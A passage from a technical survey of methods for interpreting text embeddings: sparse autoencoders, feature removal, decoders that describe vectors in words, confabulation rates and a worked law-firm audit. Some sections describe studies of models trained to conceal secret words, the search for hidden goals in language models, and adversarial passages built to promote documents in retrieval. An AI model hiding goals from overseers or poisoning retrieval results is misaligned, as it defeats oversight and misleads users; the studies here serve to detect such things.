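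However, stable features are not necessarily the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps the top $k$ features for each input, recovered 43 percent.

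They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The names of the resulting features scored 0.87 for quality, compared with 0.90 for normally trained autoencoders. One version only required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, which left up to 36 percent of its squared length free to learn. This makes the comparison less damning, but a high naming score is still weak evidence that training found anything special.

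All four studies used the internal vectors of language models, so their percentages may not hold for embeddings. The check is easy to repeat by training several dictionaries on the same embeddings. An explanation is more trustworthy if its features appear in all of them.

### Switching a feature off and ranking again

For explaining search results, whether the scores depend on a feature matters more than whether the feature is canonical. To test this, the tester removes the feature's direction $w$ (scaled to length one) from a document's embedding, as in the test of a probe's direction. This lowers the embedding's dot product with the query by $(q \cdot w)(d \cdot w)$. The tester then rescales the embedding and ranks the documents again. Setting the feature's number in the code to zero is a different test. In the lease example, "ending a contract" is already zero in the code of the clause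 that waives notice, yet removing its direction from the embedding lowers the dot product by $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Searching with decoded vectors would also mix the feature's effect with the reconstruction error.

In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) edited the original embeddings of E5-large. They trained small networks that take a document's embedding and predict the embeddings of its summary, its purpose and a set of questions and answers about it. A feature counted as shared if it was active in the query and in either the document or one of these predictions. For a passage by Marx, an ordinary autoencoder found shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while the new method found "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

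Removing the shared features lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and keeping only those features raised it. Features active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect. Some of this is expected, because a direction on which both texts score positively always adds to their dot product. The comparison with an ordinary autoencoder is more informative. Removing the same number of features had a larger effect on average with the new method.

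In a separate test, Cai and colleagues used 30 percent of the queries to choose features associated with relevance, then weakened those features and ranked documents for the remaining queries. Results got worse on most datasets. This is stronger evidence than an earlier test in which Kang and colleagues strengthened the query's top feature in documents they knew were relevant and reached a perfect mean reciprocal rank. Strengthening almost any direction that is prominent in the query's embedding would have moved those documents up. Kang and colleagues describe the link between features and results as correlational.

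None of these tests uses a feature's name, so they can show that a direction matters even if its name is wrong. To check both the name and whether the direction matters, the law firm could remove a feature named "notice required" from its embeddings and rank minimal pairs again. If the name is right and the search tool relies on the feature, pairs that differ only in whether they require notice should move closer together in score, while pairs that differ in lease length should hardly change.

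## Describing an embedding in natural language

A language model can take a whole embedding as input and describe it in natural language, for example as "a clause in an office lease that requires three months' notice". Such descriptions are more detailed than the short feature names of a sparse autoencoder. Unlike inversion, this method doesn't have to recover the exact wording, so it can handle longer texts and even vectors that no text produced. However, the descriptions are harder to check, because many different sentences could describe the same vector and a language model writes fluently even when it misinterprets the vector.

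### Putting an embedding into a prompt

Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, put an embedding into a language model's prompt in place of one token's starting vector, so that the model receives the words "Provide the text of the abstract" followed by the embedding. Their embeddings come from BGE-large and have 1,024 numbers, but the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, expects 4,096. A small network called an adapter converts one into the other:

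$$A(e) = W_1\,\max(0,\; W_0 e + b_0) + b_1.$$

Training adjusts the adapter and a small set of extra weights inside Llama to make the correct answer more probable. The data come from 190,654 clinical trial abstracts. In some examples, the model has to write the abstract, one of its sections or a plain-language summary. In others, it receives two embeddings and has to list five similarities or five differences between the trials. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference summaries and comparisons. Training on 1.2 million examples took about 13 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

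Ondov and colleagues embedded each generated abstract and computed its cosine with the embedding of the original. The average was 0.86 for ctELM and 0.82 for a version of Vec2Text that they had trained further on the same abstracts and given a separate embedding for every section. As with Vec2Text's drafts, a high cosine did not rule out factual errors. When a language model judged whether the two abstracts described the same trial, ctELM scored only 0.34 out of 1, and Vec2Text scored 0.26. ctELM replaced the drug tropisetron with the related granisetron and turned 463 patients into 1,000. It also changed "daily interruption of sedation" to "daily sedation", which is close to the opposite treatment.

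### Vectors that match no text

ctELM can also write an abstract for a trial that never took place. Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of random pairs of abstracts and decoded the averages. Two of the researchers, both with medical degrees, then saw each generated abstract next to a real one and tried to pick the real one. They chose the generated abstract in 44 percent of 50 pairs, where 50 percent would mean that they could not tell the difference. Vec2Text's abstracts fooled them once in 50 pairs, although it had worked from unaltered embeddings.

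This shows that the abstracts are plausible, but a decoder that ignored the vector and wrote about any realistic trial would do just as well. The cosine between the generated abstract and the averaged vector, 0.82, does depend on the vector, but it is less impressive than it may look. If two embeddings have a cosine of $c$ to each other, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ to their average (the formula for the mean of $n$ query embeddings, with $n = 2$). For $c = 0.35$ this is 0.82. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.31 between random texts in BGE-large, and two clinical trials are presumably more alike than that. A decoder that copied one of the two original abstracts would therefore score about as well as ctELM, or better. Testing whether an abstract combines two trials would require comparing it with each of them separately.

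Editing embeddings gives better evidence that the decoder uses specific information in them. Ondov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate trials with only male participants from trials with only female ones. They used 50 real abstracts and a copy of each in which GPT-4o had reversed the participants' sex, so the two groups differed in little else. They then added the classifier's direction to the embeddings of other trials and decoded the results. A small addition produced a mixture of male, female and unspecified participants, and a larger one changed the sex in all the trials. A direction for age worked similarly. The test does not measure how much these directions affect BGE's similarity scores.

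*SemCSE-Multi* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) decodes points on a map of research about invasive species into text. Its embedding model gives each paper a separate 150-number embedding for each of several aspects, such as the species or the hypothesis. For training, a language model wrote up to four one-sentence summaries of each aspect for 37,786 abstracts. An adapter turns an embedding into five vectors, which Llama 3 8B processes as if they were tokens. Training changes only the adapter and a few extra input vectors, while Llama's weights stay fixed.

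Brinner and Zarrieß measured how well the decoder predicted the summaries of 954 new papers. The table gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the decoder was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Aspect | Correct embedding | Embedding rebuilt from the map | Another paper's embedding | No embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (general) | 5.9 | 8.2 | 22.5 | 53.9 |
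| Species | 5.0 | 5.9 | 13.9 | 37.9 |
| Methodology | 5.4 | 6.7 | 16.4 | 94.1 |
| Recommendation | 13.1 | 17.8 | 27.1 | 65.5 |

Swapping in another paper's embedding raises the perplexity two- to fourfold, so the decoder uses the embedding and doesn't just write typical sentences about the aspect. But the swap probably overstates how much the correct embedding contributes, because a wrong embedding leads the decoder to predict the wrong species, which is worse than having no information. Training a second decoder on the same summaries without any embeddings would give a fairer baseline. The decoder did worst on recommendations, probably because few abstracts make any and the model that wrote the summaries sometimes invented them.

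A method called t-SNE places the papers on a two-dimensional map, keeping papers with similar embeddings close together. To describe an empty point, Brinner and Zarrieß search for a 150-number embedding that t-SNE would place there, and decode it. They tested this by putting a paper on the map, removing it and rebuilding its embedding from the empty spot. Perplexity rose only a little. But a real paper had occupied each of these spots, so the test does not cover large gaps where no paper falls, even though the decoder will produce fluent descriptions for those too.

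### Natural language autoencoders

Both of these decoders learn from examples of correct output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reduce this need by training two language models together. One, the verbalizer, describes a vector $h$ in words. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$ that should be as close as possible to $h$. Training goes roughly as follows:

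1. Another language model writes summaries of the texts behind a sample of vectors, and both networks start by learning from these.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a new vector.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the vector from each description, with an error of $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, and the reconstructor learns from the same pairs.

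A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the first step. Without the penalty, the two networks could develop a code that lets them rebuild the vector perfectly but that a reader can't understand.

Natural language autoencoders take hidden states as input. These are the vectors that a language model computes for each token to predict the next one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use hidden states from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The studies in the rest of this section also use hidden states, so applying these results to embedding models is an inference. It is reasonable in some respects, because the Qwen3 embedding models began as language models and output the last hidden state of the final token. However, contrastive training has changed what that vector contains. A language model's hidden state may also hold plans for the text it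 is about to write, which an embedding model does not need.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged hidden states over windows of different lengths before describing them, much as mean pooling does to produce an embedding. In one test, they used models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word showed up mostly in descriptions of a single position and became harder to recover as the window grew. In another test, a model had made up a fact over a stretch of text, and signs of this became easier to find with a longer window, until the window was longer than the stretch. If embeddings behave similarly, a description of a mean-pooled embedding should capture information present throughout the text and lose a detail that affects only one token vector.

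### Identifying a vector without explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a page for general readers, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld dispute this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Their example is a description with two claims, that a vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false one that moves the rebuilt vector no further from the original, would leave the score unchanged.

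Reconstruction is usually scored by the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the vectors. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received no description at all, only the last twelve tokens of the original text, and it scored 0.64 on a smaller model. Quoting a few words of the input can therefore rebuild much of a hidden state without explaining anything about it.

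Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also removed single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much the error grew. Removing a true claim raised the error more than removing a false one, which counts in the method's favour. But removing a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than removing an unrelated false claim. The trends were noisy, and Šekrst and Geld take them as a sign that descriptions score well for being close to the right region of the space, and that true claims help only because they are usually the closest.

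Besides using the reconstruction score, the method's developers tested whether editing a description changed the model's behavior. In one case, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its hidden state at the line break suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", and the model's choices changed.

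Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits link the vector to the behaviour, but they think the edits are weaker evidence that the vector is what the model believes. Adding "penalized" might work like adding an instruction to the prompt, which would change the behaviour whether or not the original vector was a belief about rewards. They also point out that researchers most want to use these tools to find hidden goals, for which there is usually no independent record to check a description against.

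This last problem is less serious for embedding models, because a tester who has the text can edit it and recompute the similarity scores.

### Does the description add anything to the input text?

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it can infer from a vector that the text mentions the United States, it can add that the currency is the dollar, even if the vector contains no information about currencies. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two older methods on six kinds of question like the one about a country's currency. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the hidden states of all the tokens in a text. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into a model that has not had this training. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave a model the original text and the question, but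 no hidden states.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as the verbalizers, so success on these questions is no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted any information beyond the input text. Li and colleagues then trained a decoder to recover the text from Llama's hidden states and gave the recovered text to an ordinary model, whose average was again 0.64.

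To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers trained the target model on facts about invented people. LIT gave the right country 72 percent of the time when a person's name hinted at it, but 3 percent of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people. When the attributes were invented too, both methods scored zero on every question. In another version, only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts. LIT still answered 12 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, which it could only do from the verbalizer's own knowledge or by guessing.

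The zero scores are less conclusive because a verbalizer had to produce made-up words it had never seen. In a version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe trained on the hidden states was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, so the facts may have been hard to read from those vectors by any method.

Natural language autoencoders have since passed a stricter test. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained with other researchers' method to conceal one of three words ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave all three versions of a model the same prompts, which contained none of the words, and applied the same verbalizer, trained only on the original model. The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another model's word at no more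 than 2.8 percent. Since the text and the verbalizer were identical, the difference must come from the hidden states.

Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions with the original text by asking the language model Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. They phrased the questions in 32 ways, and with almost every phrasing, Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did far better from the text alone. The descriptions contained information that the smaller model couldn't report when asked, but a user who only wanted to know the author's native language would do better to give the text to a stronger model. Some of the verbalizer's skill may also come from its first training step, in which it learned from a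 stronger model's summaries.

The results were weaker for questions about why a model behaved as it did. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered wrongly, they used the description to judge whether the mark had caused the error. The scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

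Whether the text-only baseline matters for embeddings depends on the purpose. Someone who steals vectors from the hospital's server does not have the patient notes, so anything a decoder recovers is a leak, even if a model given the notes could do better. The baseline does matter to the law firm, which already has its leases and wants to know how the search tool represents them.

### Invented details

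In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often the descriptions contain confabulations, meaning details the text doesn't support. A language model split each description into claims and checked them against the text the target model had read. For the four autoencoders released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 76 to 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis.

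These rates may overstate the problem. The judge had only the text up to the vector's position, so a correct claim about what the model would generate next could count as unsupported. Even so, a reader should check any detail in such a description before trusting it.

Another language model used the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options, and was right 97 to 99 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues also swapped the descriptions of nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who had lent the book. At the start of training, in the autoencoders they trained themselves, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the swapped one, and later it was three to eleven times as probable. But invented details also became more common over the same period. The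 combined measure of unsupported claims and writing errors rose with reconstruction quality, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 in the three models.

A false detail can help the reconstructor. A wrong full name may still tell it that the text has just given somebody's full name, which could be most of what it needs. The opposite problem also occurs, as some true information earns no reward. Suppose that all vectors have length one, and let $\mu$ be the average of all the vectors that a description could refer to. The lowest average error that any rebuilt vector of length one can achieve is

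$$2 - 2\|\mu\|.$$

Suppose a vector is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The four possible vectors average to zero, so the lowest error is 2. A correct description of the vector as horizontal rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero, so the error stays at 2.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward in their method, Flow-NLA. They add random noise to the vector and have the reconstructor remove it using the description. If a noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as "right". The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

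| Model described | Released autoencoder | Retrained with the same method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions stayed about as useful as before, but well over half of their claims are still unsupported. The new reward does not directly penalize false claims.

### Training a decoder to invent less

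In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a decoder reconstructs the text from a hidden state without access to the question. A separate language model then answers the question from the reconstruction alone, so a person can read the reconstruction and see where an error arose. The researchers improve the decoder with preference training, in which they generate eight reconstructions of each text, score them and train the decoder to favour a high-scoring one over a low-scoring one. The score depends on whether a model can use the reconstruction to answer questions about the main point and a detail, and on how many names and numbers match the original.

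Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a type of text that was not in its training data. They compared it with three verbalizers that answer questions directly from the hidden state. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct verbalizers | 1–9 | 87–99 | 32–39 | 99–100 |
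| Reconstruction first | 0 | 6 | 49 | 96 |
| Same, after preference training | 3 | 10 | 27 | 70 |
| No information about the patient | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

Invented names fell from about nine in ten to one in ten, probably because of the separate reconstruction. A verbalizer that has to answer "What is the patient's name?" will usually produce a name, while a reconstruction can leave it out, so the second model has no name to output. Preference training did not cause the drop, since the rate was already 6 percent before it and rose slightly afterwards. None of the methods recovered many correct names.

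Preference training improved recovery of the main point. For instance, on a separate set of harmful requests, the share whose intent the method recovered rose from 64 to 77 percent. But preference training reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to 70 percent, the same as with no information. It also made the output more repetitive. On the main test set, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6 to 28 percent.

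Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly. A language model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and gave credit for correct, specific claims. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For a text about a Cornell Korean Language Program event, the ordinary verbalizer invented a club at Loyola University Chicago, while the rewarded one described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims considerably more accurate with little added vagueness, but it also made the verbalizer somewhat less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had inserted into the hidden states.

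After the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and about the methods behind answers to maths problems, although reconstruction kept improving. A tester who chose the version with the best reconstruction would have missed this decline.

### Checking a description of an embedding

Suppose that the law firm trains a decoder like ctELM on its leases, and the decoder describes one embedding as "an office lease that requires three months' notice, as is usual in the city". Four checks would show how much of this to believe:

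1. Give a language model the lease without the embedding and ask for a description. If it also adds "as is usual in the city", that phrase probably comes from general knowledge about leases and is no evidence about the embedding.
2. Swap the embedding for that of a nearly identical lease that waives notice. If the decoder still writes that the lease requires notice, it was guessing the more common case. Swapping in a recipe would be too easy a test.
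3. Split the descriptions of many leases into single claims and check them against the texts, with separate error rates for subjects, names and numbers. The firm can use these rates as a guide when it has only a vector and no text.
4. Change the notice period in the lease, embed it again and compare its scores for real queries. This tests whether the search tool uses the detail, which the other checks cannot do.

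If the text is lost, the firm could imitate the fourth check with a reconstructor $R$ that turns descriptions into embeddings. Let $d$ be the original description and $d'$ the same description with the notice period changed. Adding $R(d') - R(d)$ to the stored embedding changes its dot product with a query $q$ by

$$q \cdot \big(R(d') - R(d)\big).$$

The firm should first test this on leases it still has. For a lease $x$ and its edited version $x'$, it can compare the predicted change with the real one, $q \cdot (E(x') - E(x))$. It should also make predictions from differences between unrelated descriptions, scaled to the same length. If those predictions are at least as accurate, the reconstructor can't show whether the search tool uses the notice period.

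## Choosing between the routes and combining them

An adversarial test shows how a model behaves on particular texts. Suppose a model gives "The tenant must give notice" a higher cosine similarity with "The tenant needn't give notice" than with a paraphrase. Anyone with access to the model can embed the three texts and get the same scores. But the tester could be wrong when generalising from these texts to other clauses, or when naming a cause for the scores.

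A decoded result is a claim about a vector's content, such as "this vector records a notice period of 45 days." The claim may be wrong because the decoder guessed a likely number. Even if it is right, it may explain nothing about a search result, because the similarity score may hardly depend on the number.

The choice of method therefore depends on what the user needs to find out. The hospital should start with inversion, because recovering a single patient name proves that its stored vectors leak, whether or not names affect similarity. A law firm choosing between two search models should start with minimal pairs, because it can give both models the same texts. If strangers can add documents to a collection, the worst case matters most, so an automatic search is needed.

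| Method | Question | Access | Main threat to faithfulness | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | How often does the model rank a chosen distinction correctly? | API | Wording or length moves the score, not meaning | Match the wording across meanings | 5 embeddings per anchor |
| Automatic search | Can any input cause a chosen failure? | Usually weights | The cause is peculiar to one odd string | Look for the same failure in readable text | About 53 minutes per passage |
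| Probe | Can a simple classifier read a chosen property? | Vectors and labels | The probe reads something correlated, or the score hardly uses the property | New topics, random labels, removal of the direction | 1 embedding per labelled text |
| Inversion | Which text produced the vector? | API and many texts | The decoder fills in likely details | Invented names and numbers | 32 to 62 hours on five GPUs, then 2 to 5 seconds per text |
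| Sparse autoencoder | Which features make up the vector? | Many vectors | Wrong names, or a residual that decides the score | Near-miss texts, repeated training, all four terms of the score | About 6 hours on one GPU for SimLM |
| Description in words | What does the vector convey? | Many texts and vectors | The language model invents details | Vectors of nearly identical texts | About 13 hours on one GPU for ctELM |

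The times come from published examples on different graphics processors (GPUs), so only large differences between them mean much.

### What the methods cost

Minimal pairs need very little computation. Frias's balanced set has 80 pairs built on 20 anchors, so a tester has to embed 20 anchors and 80 variants, or 100 texts. A more precise test is still cheap. If a model ranks about 70 percent of the anchors correctly, the margin of error with $n$ anchors is roughly

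$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}},$$

which falls to 5 percentage points at about 320 anchors. With four variants each, that makes 1,600 embeddings. Writing and checking the texts takes much longer than embedding them, but the tester can reuse them on every new model.

A probe needs one embedding per labelled text, but no new ones if the texts are already in the index. Labelling takes the most effort. If a lawyer takes 20 seconds to label a clause, 5,000 clauses take about 28 hours. The controls add almost no work, since retraining with random labels uses the same embeddings.

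An automatic search needs no labels but far more computation. At GASLITE's usual settings, one passage can take 5,000 gradient computations (50 in each of 100 rounds) and 256,000 forward passes through the model, 2,560 times as many forward passes as Frias's whole set requires. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed 4,000 seconds per passage on one consumer graphics card, and GASLITE used about 80 percent of that, or 53 minutes. Ten passages take about nine hours. The number of target queries hardly affects the time, because the program only uses their mean. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that stopping early would often have given the same result. However, the passages rarely work on another model. Those they tested transferred mainly between closely related models, such as Contriever and Contriever-MS, or E5 and Arctic, which its developers trained from E5.

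Inversion has a large one-off cost and a small cost per text. Elaasar and Lopes trained each Vec2Text decoder on five GPUs:

| Embedding model | Inverter | Corrector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 4 h 2 min | 27 h 58 min | 32 h |
| text-embedding-3-small | 13 h 5 min | 48 h 28 min | 61 h 33 min |
| mistral-embed | 15 h 1 min | 45 h 56 min | 60 h 57 min |

The times for the two commercial models include waiting for the providers' APIs, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the waiting separately. The roughly 29 extra hours are therefore not evidence that these models are harder to invert.

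Once trained, the GTR-base decoder processed 800 texts in about 25 minutes on one GPU, or 1.9 seconds per text. The commercial models took 55 to 60 minutes, because the program had to send each new draft to the API. A more thorough attack, with more corrections per text, would take longer.

Training the GTR-base decoder took $5 \times 32 = 160$ GPU-hours, or 576,000 GPU-seconds. Spread over $N$ decoded texts, the cost per text is about

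$$\frac{576{,}000}{N} + 1.9 \text{ seconds}.$$

Averaged over 800 texts, training and decoding take 12 minutes per text, almost all of it training. Decoding takes as long as training only at about 300,000 texts. A tester who wants to know whether twenty notes are recoverable should therefore look for a published decoder first, though one trained on texts of a different length may do badly.

The same arithmetic applies when a tester uses a decoder to write adversarial passages, as Zhuang and colleagues did at five seconds per passage. If we ignore the difference in hardware, 160 GPU-hours would be enough to produce about 180 passages with GASLITE. The decoder therefore takes less compute than the search only when the tester needs more passages than that, and its passages have to resemble normal text and may score lower.

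Sparse autoencoders and describing decoders also need to be trained once for each embedding model. Naming the 24,576 features of the SimLM dictionary would cost about 5 dollars at the rate Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated, 200 dollars per million features. Checking the names, or the separate claims in a description, takes more work.

### One audit from start to finish

This example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Lawyers at a law firm search for clauses that require notice and keep finding clauses that waive it. The firm wants to know why, and whether it can fix the problem without replacing the embedding model.

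In a matched test, a lawyer writes 200 anchors and four variants of each, covering the same meaning and the reversed meaning in both close and distant wording. The same-meaning variant ranks above the reversal for 56 percent of anchors in close wording and 54 percent in distant wording. The margin of error is about 7 points, so neither result clearly differs from guessing, and the tool does miss reversals. A result of 95 percent would have shown that the model handles this distinction, and the firm would have looked for another cause, such as how the tool cuts leases into passages. A result of 10 percent would have meant that the model was reliably wrong and so was responding to some difference between the texts. The lawyer would then have had to check the variants for an unintended difference.

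To build a probe, the firm labels 600 other clauses by polarity, meaning whether the clause says something must happen or need not happen. Both groups contain the same number of negation words ("must not leave without notice" states a duty), so counting "not" doesn't help. The firm trains the probe on clauses about rent and repairs and tests it on clauses about notice. The probe is right 92 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent after training on random labels and 58 percent with averaged word vectors, so the embeddings encode polarity. If the probe had failed, the firm would have tried more labels and a nonlinear probe. If those had failed too, it would have had no direction to adjust and might have needed another model.

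**Removing and amplifying the direction.** Suppose that each embedding has length one, with a content part and a polarity coordinate of $0.1$ for a duty or $-0.1$ for its absence. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the content parts of query and document. If the firm multiplies the query's polarity coordinate by a factor $\lambda$, the score becomes

$$0.99\rho + 0.01\lambda \quad\text{or}\quad 0.99\rho - 0.01\lambda,$$

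with a plus sign if the two texts agree in polarity and a minus sign if they disagree. Only the query changes, so the firm doesn't have to rebuild its index. The table gives the scores of three texts for the query "The tenant must give notice". The query no longer has length one, so the scores are dot products and can exceed 1.

| Factor $\lambda$ | Paraphrase ($\rho = 0.93$) | Reversal ($\rho = 0.96$) | "The oven must be hot" ($\rho = 0.10$) |
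|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.099 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.931 | 0.940 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.920 | 0.129 |
| 50 | 1.421 | 0.450 | 0.599 |

The unchanged model ranks the reversal first by 0.010. Removing polarity increases its lead to 0.030, so the score was already using polarity but giving it too little weight. Multiplying polarity's contribution by any factor above about 1.5 corrects the order. A factor of 50 is much too large, because a line from a recipe then outranks a lease clause about notice.

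The firm repeats this on all its anchors. It uses half of them to choose a factor, settles on 3, and finds that the model now ranks 88 percent of the other half correctly. Amplifying random directions by the same factor leaves the accuracy at about 55 percent. Other combinations of results would have led to other conclusions:

| Removing the direction | Amplifying it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
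| Ranking gets worse | Ranking improves | The score uses polarity but gives it too little weight |
| No more effect than random directions | Ranking improves | The embedding encodes polarity, but the score hardly uses it |
| No more effect than random directions | No more effect than random directions | The probe reads something that does not separate these pairs |
| Ranking improves | Ranking gets worse | The direction works against the correct order |

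The factor may suit only the first lawyer's way of writing reversals. To test this, a second lawyer, who has not seen the first set, writes 200 new anchors and their variants based on real queries. The repair raises accuracy on these from 55 to 79 percent, so it works less well than the first set suggested. If accuracy had stayed at 55 percent, the repair would have been useless outside the first lawyer's examples, but the probe's finding would still have been valid.

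The firm also reruns a sample of ordinary queries to check whether their results got worse. If they did, it can amplify polarity only for queries that state or deny a duty. Finally, it should run an automatic search against the repaired score, because a document with polarity coordinate $z$ now gains $0.3z$ from that coordinate instead of $0.1z$, so somebody could promote a document by filling it with duties.

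Without that last search, the audit needs 1,000 embeddings for the first set, 600 for the probe and 1,000 for the fresh pairs. The total of 2,600 is about one percent of the forward passes needed for a single GASLITE passage.

### Audits of real models

The closest published match to this procedure is *Similarity Is Not Logic*, which examines how CLIP ranks photographs. For the query "no X", a photograph without the object should outrank one with it, but this happened only 11 percent of the time. The model could recognise the objects, since the query "a X" ranked photographs correctly 88 percent of the time. The word "no" had little effect, and the rankings for the two queries were correlated at 0.94.

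To look for the missing information, the researchers split a query's embedding $t$ into a part that they could build from the embeddings of the named objects alone, and a remainder $t_\perp$:

$$t = t_{\text{objects}} + t_\perp, \qquad t_\lambda = t_{\text{objects}} + \lambda t_\perp.$$

For "not A" queries, ranking photographs by the remainder alone was correct 68 percent of the time, and amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on these queries from 12 to about 66 percent. For "neither A nor B" queries, the remainder alone was correct only 17 percent of the time, so amplifying it could not help (the last row of the outcomes table above).

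A score of 17 percent is still informative, because reversing the ranking would make it right 83 percent of the time. The researchers found that the remainder tends to favour photographs that contain the named objects, so the low score doesn't mean that CLIP encodes "neither" with the wrong sign. Reversing the remainder would just penalise those objects, and someone would first have to know that the query excludes them.

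Their own repair takes this step explicitly. A separate program identifies the objects the query excludes, CLIP scores each object, and the program reverses the scores of the excluded ones. This was correct on 89 percent of "no X" queries, compared with 9 to 19 percent for five versions of CLIP that developers had retrained with negated captions or similar examples. The 89 percent follows almost directly from CLIP's 88 percent on "a X" queries, so NegBench, a set of questions by other researchers, is a better test. There, the repair raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 27 to 65 percent.

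For text, Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested a repair that changes the weight of each coordinate. A rule-based program negated sentences from a collection of paraphrases, and ten models had to rank the real paraphrase above the negated sentence. Cao then measured how much each coordinate contributed to the correct order. With $t$, $p$ and $n$ as the embeddings of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, all scaled to length one, the contribution of coordinate $k$ is the average over the training examples of

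$$v_k = t_k p_k - t_k n_k.$$

Cao scaled these averages so that the largest is 1, then gave each coordinate a weight proportional to $e^{a v_k}$. The constant $a$, chosen on the training data, sets how strongly the weights favour helpful coordinates. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the eight newer models. SemAntoNeg, a harder test by other researchers, combines negation with antonyms and offers three candidates, so guessing gives 33 percent accuracy.

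| Examples used to learn the weights | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based negations | New rule-based negations | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| Rule-based negations | SemAntoNeg | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| 200 items from SemAntoNeg | Other SemAntoNeg items | 59.2 | 73.7 |

Weights learned from simple negations gave about half as large a gain on the harder test. For gte-base and e5-large, the gain on that test was less than a tenth of a point. But 200 harder examples, with four texts each, were enough for a gain of 14.5 points, so the final embeddings must contain useful information that the simple examples did not reveal. Some of the larger gain may come from patterns peculiar to SemAntoNeg, and testing those weights on a third dataset would help measure how much.

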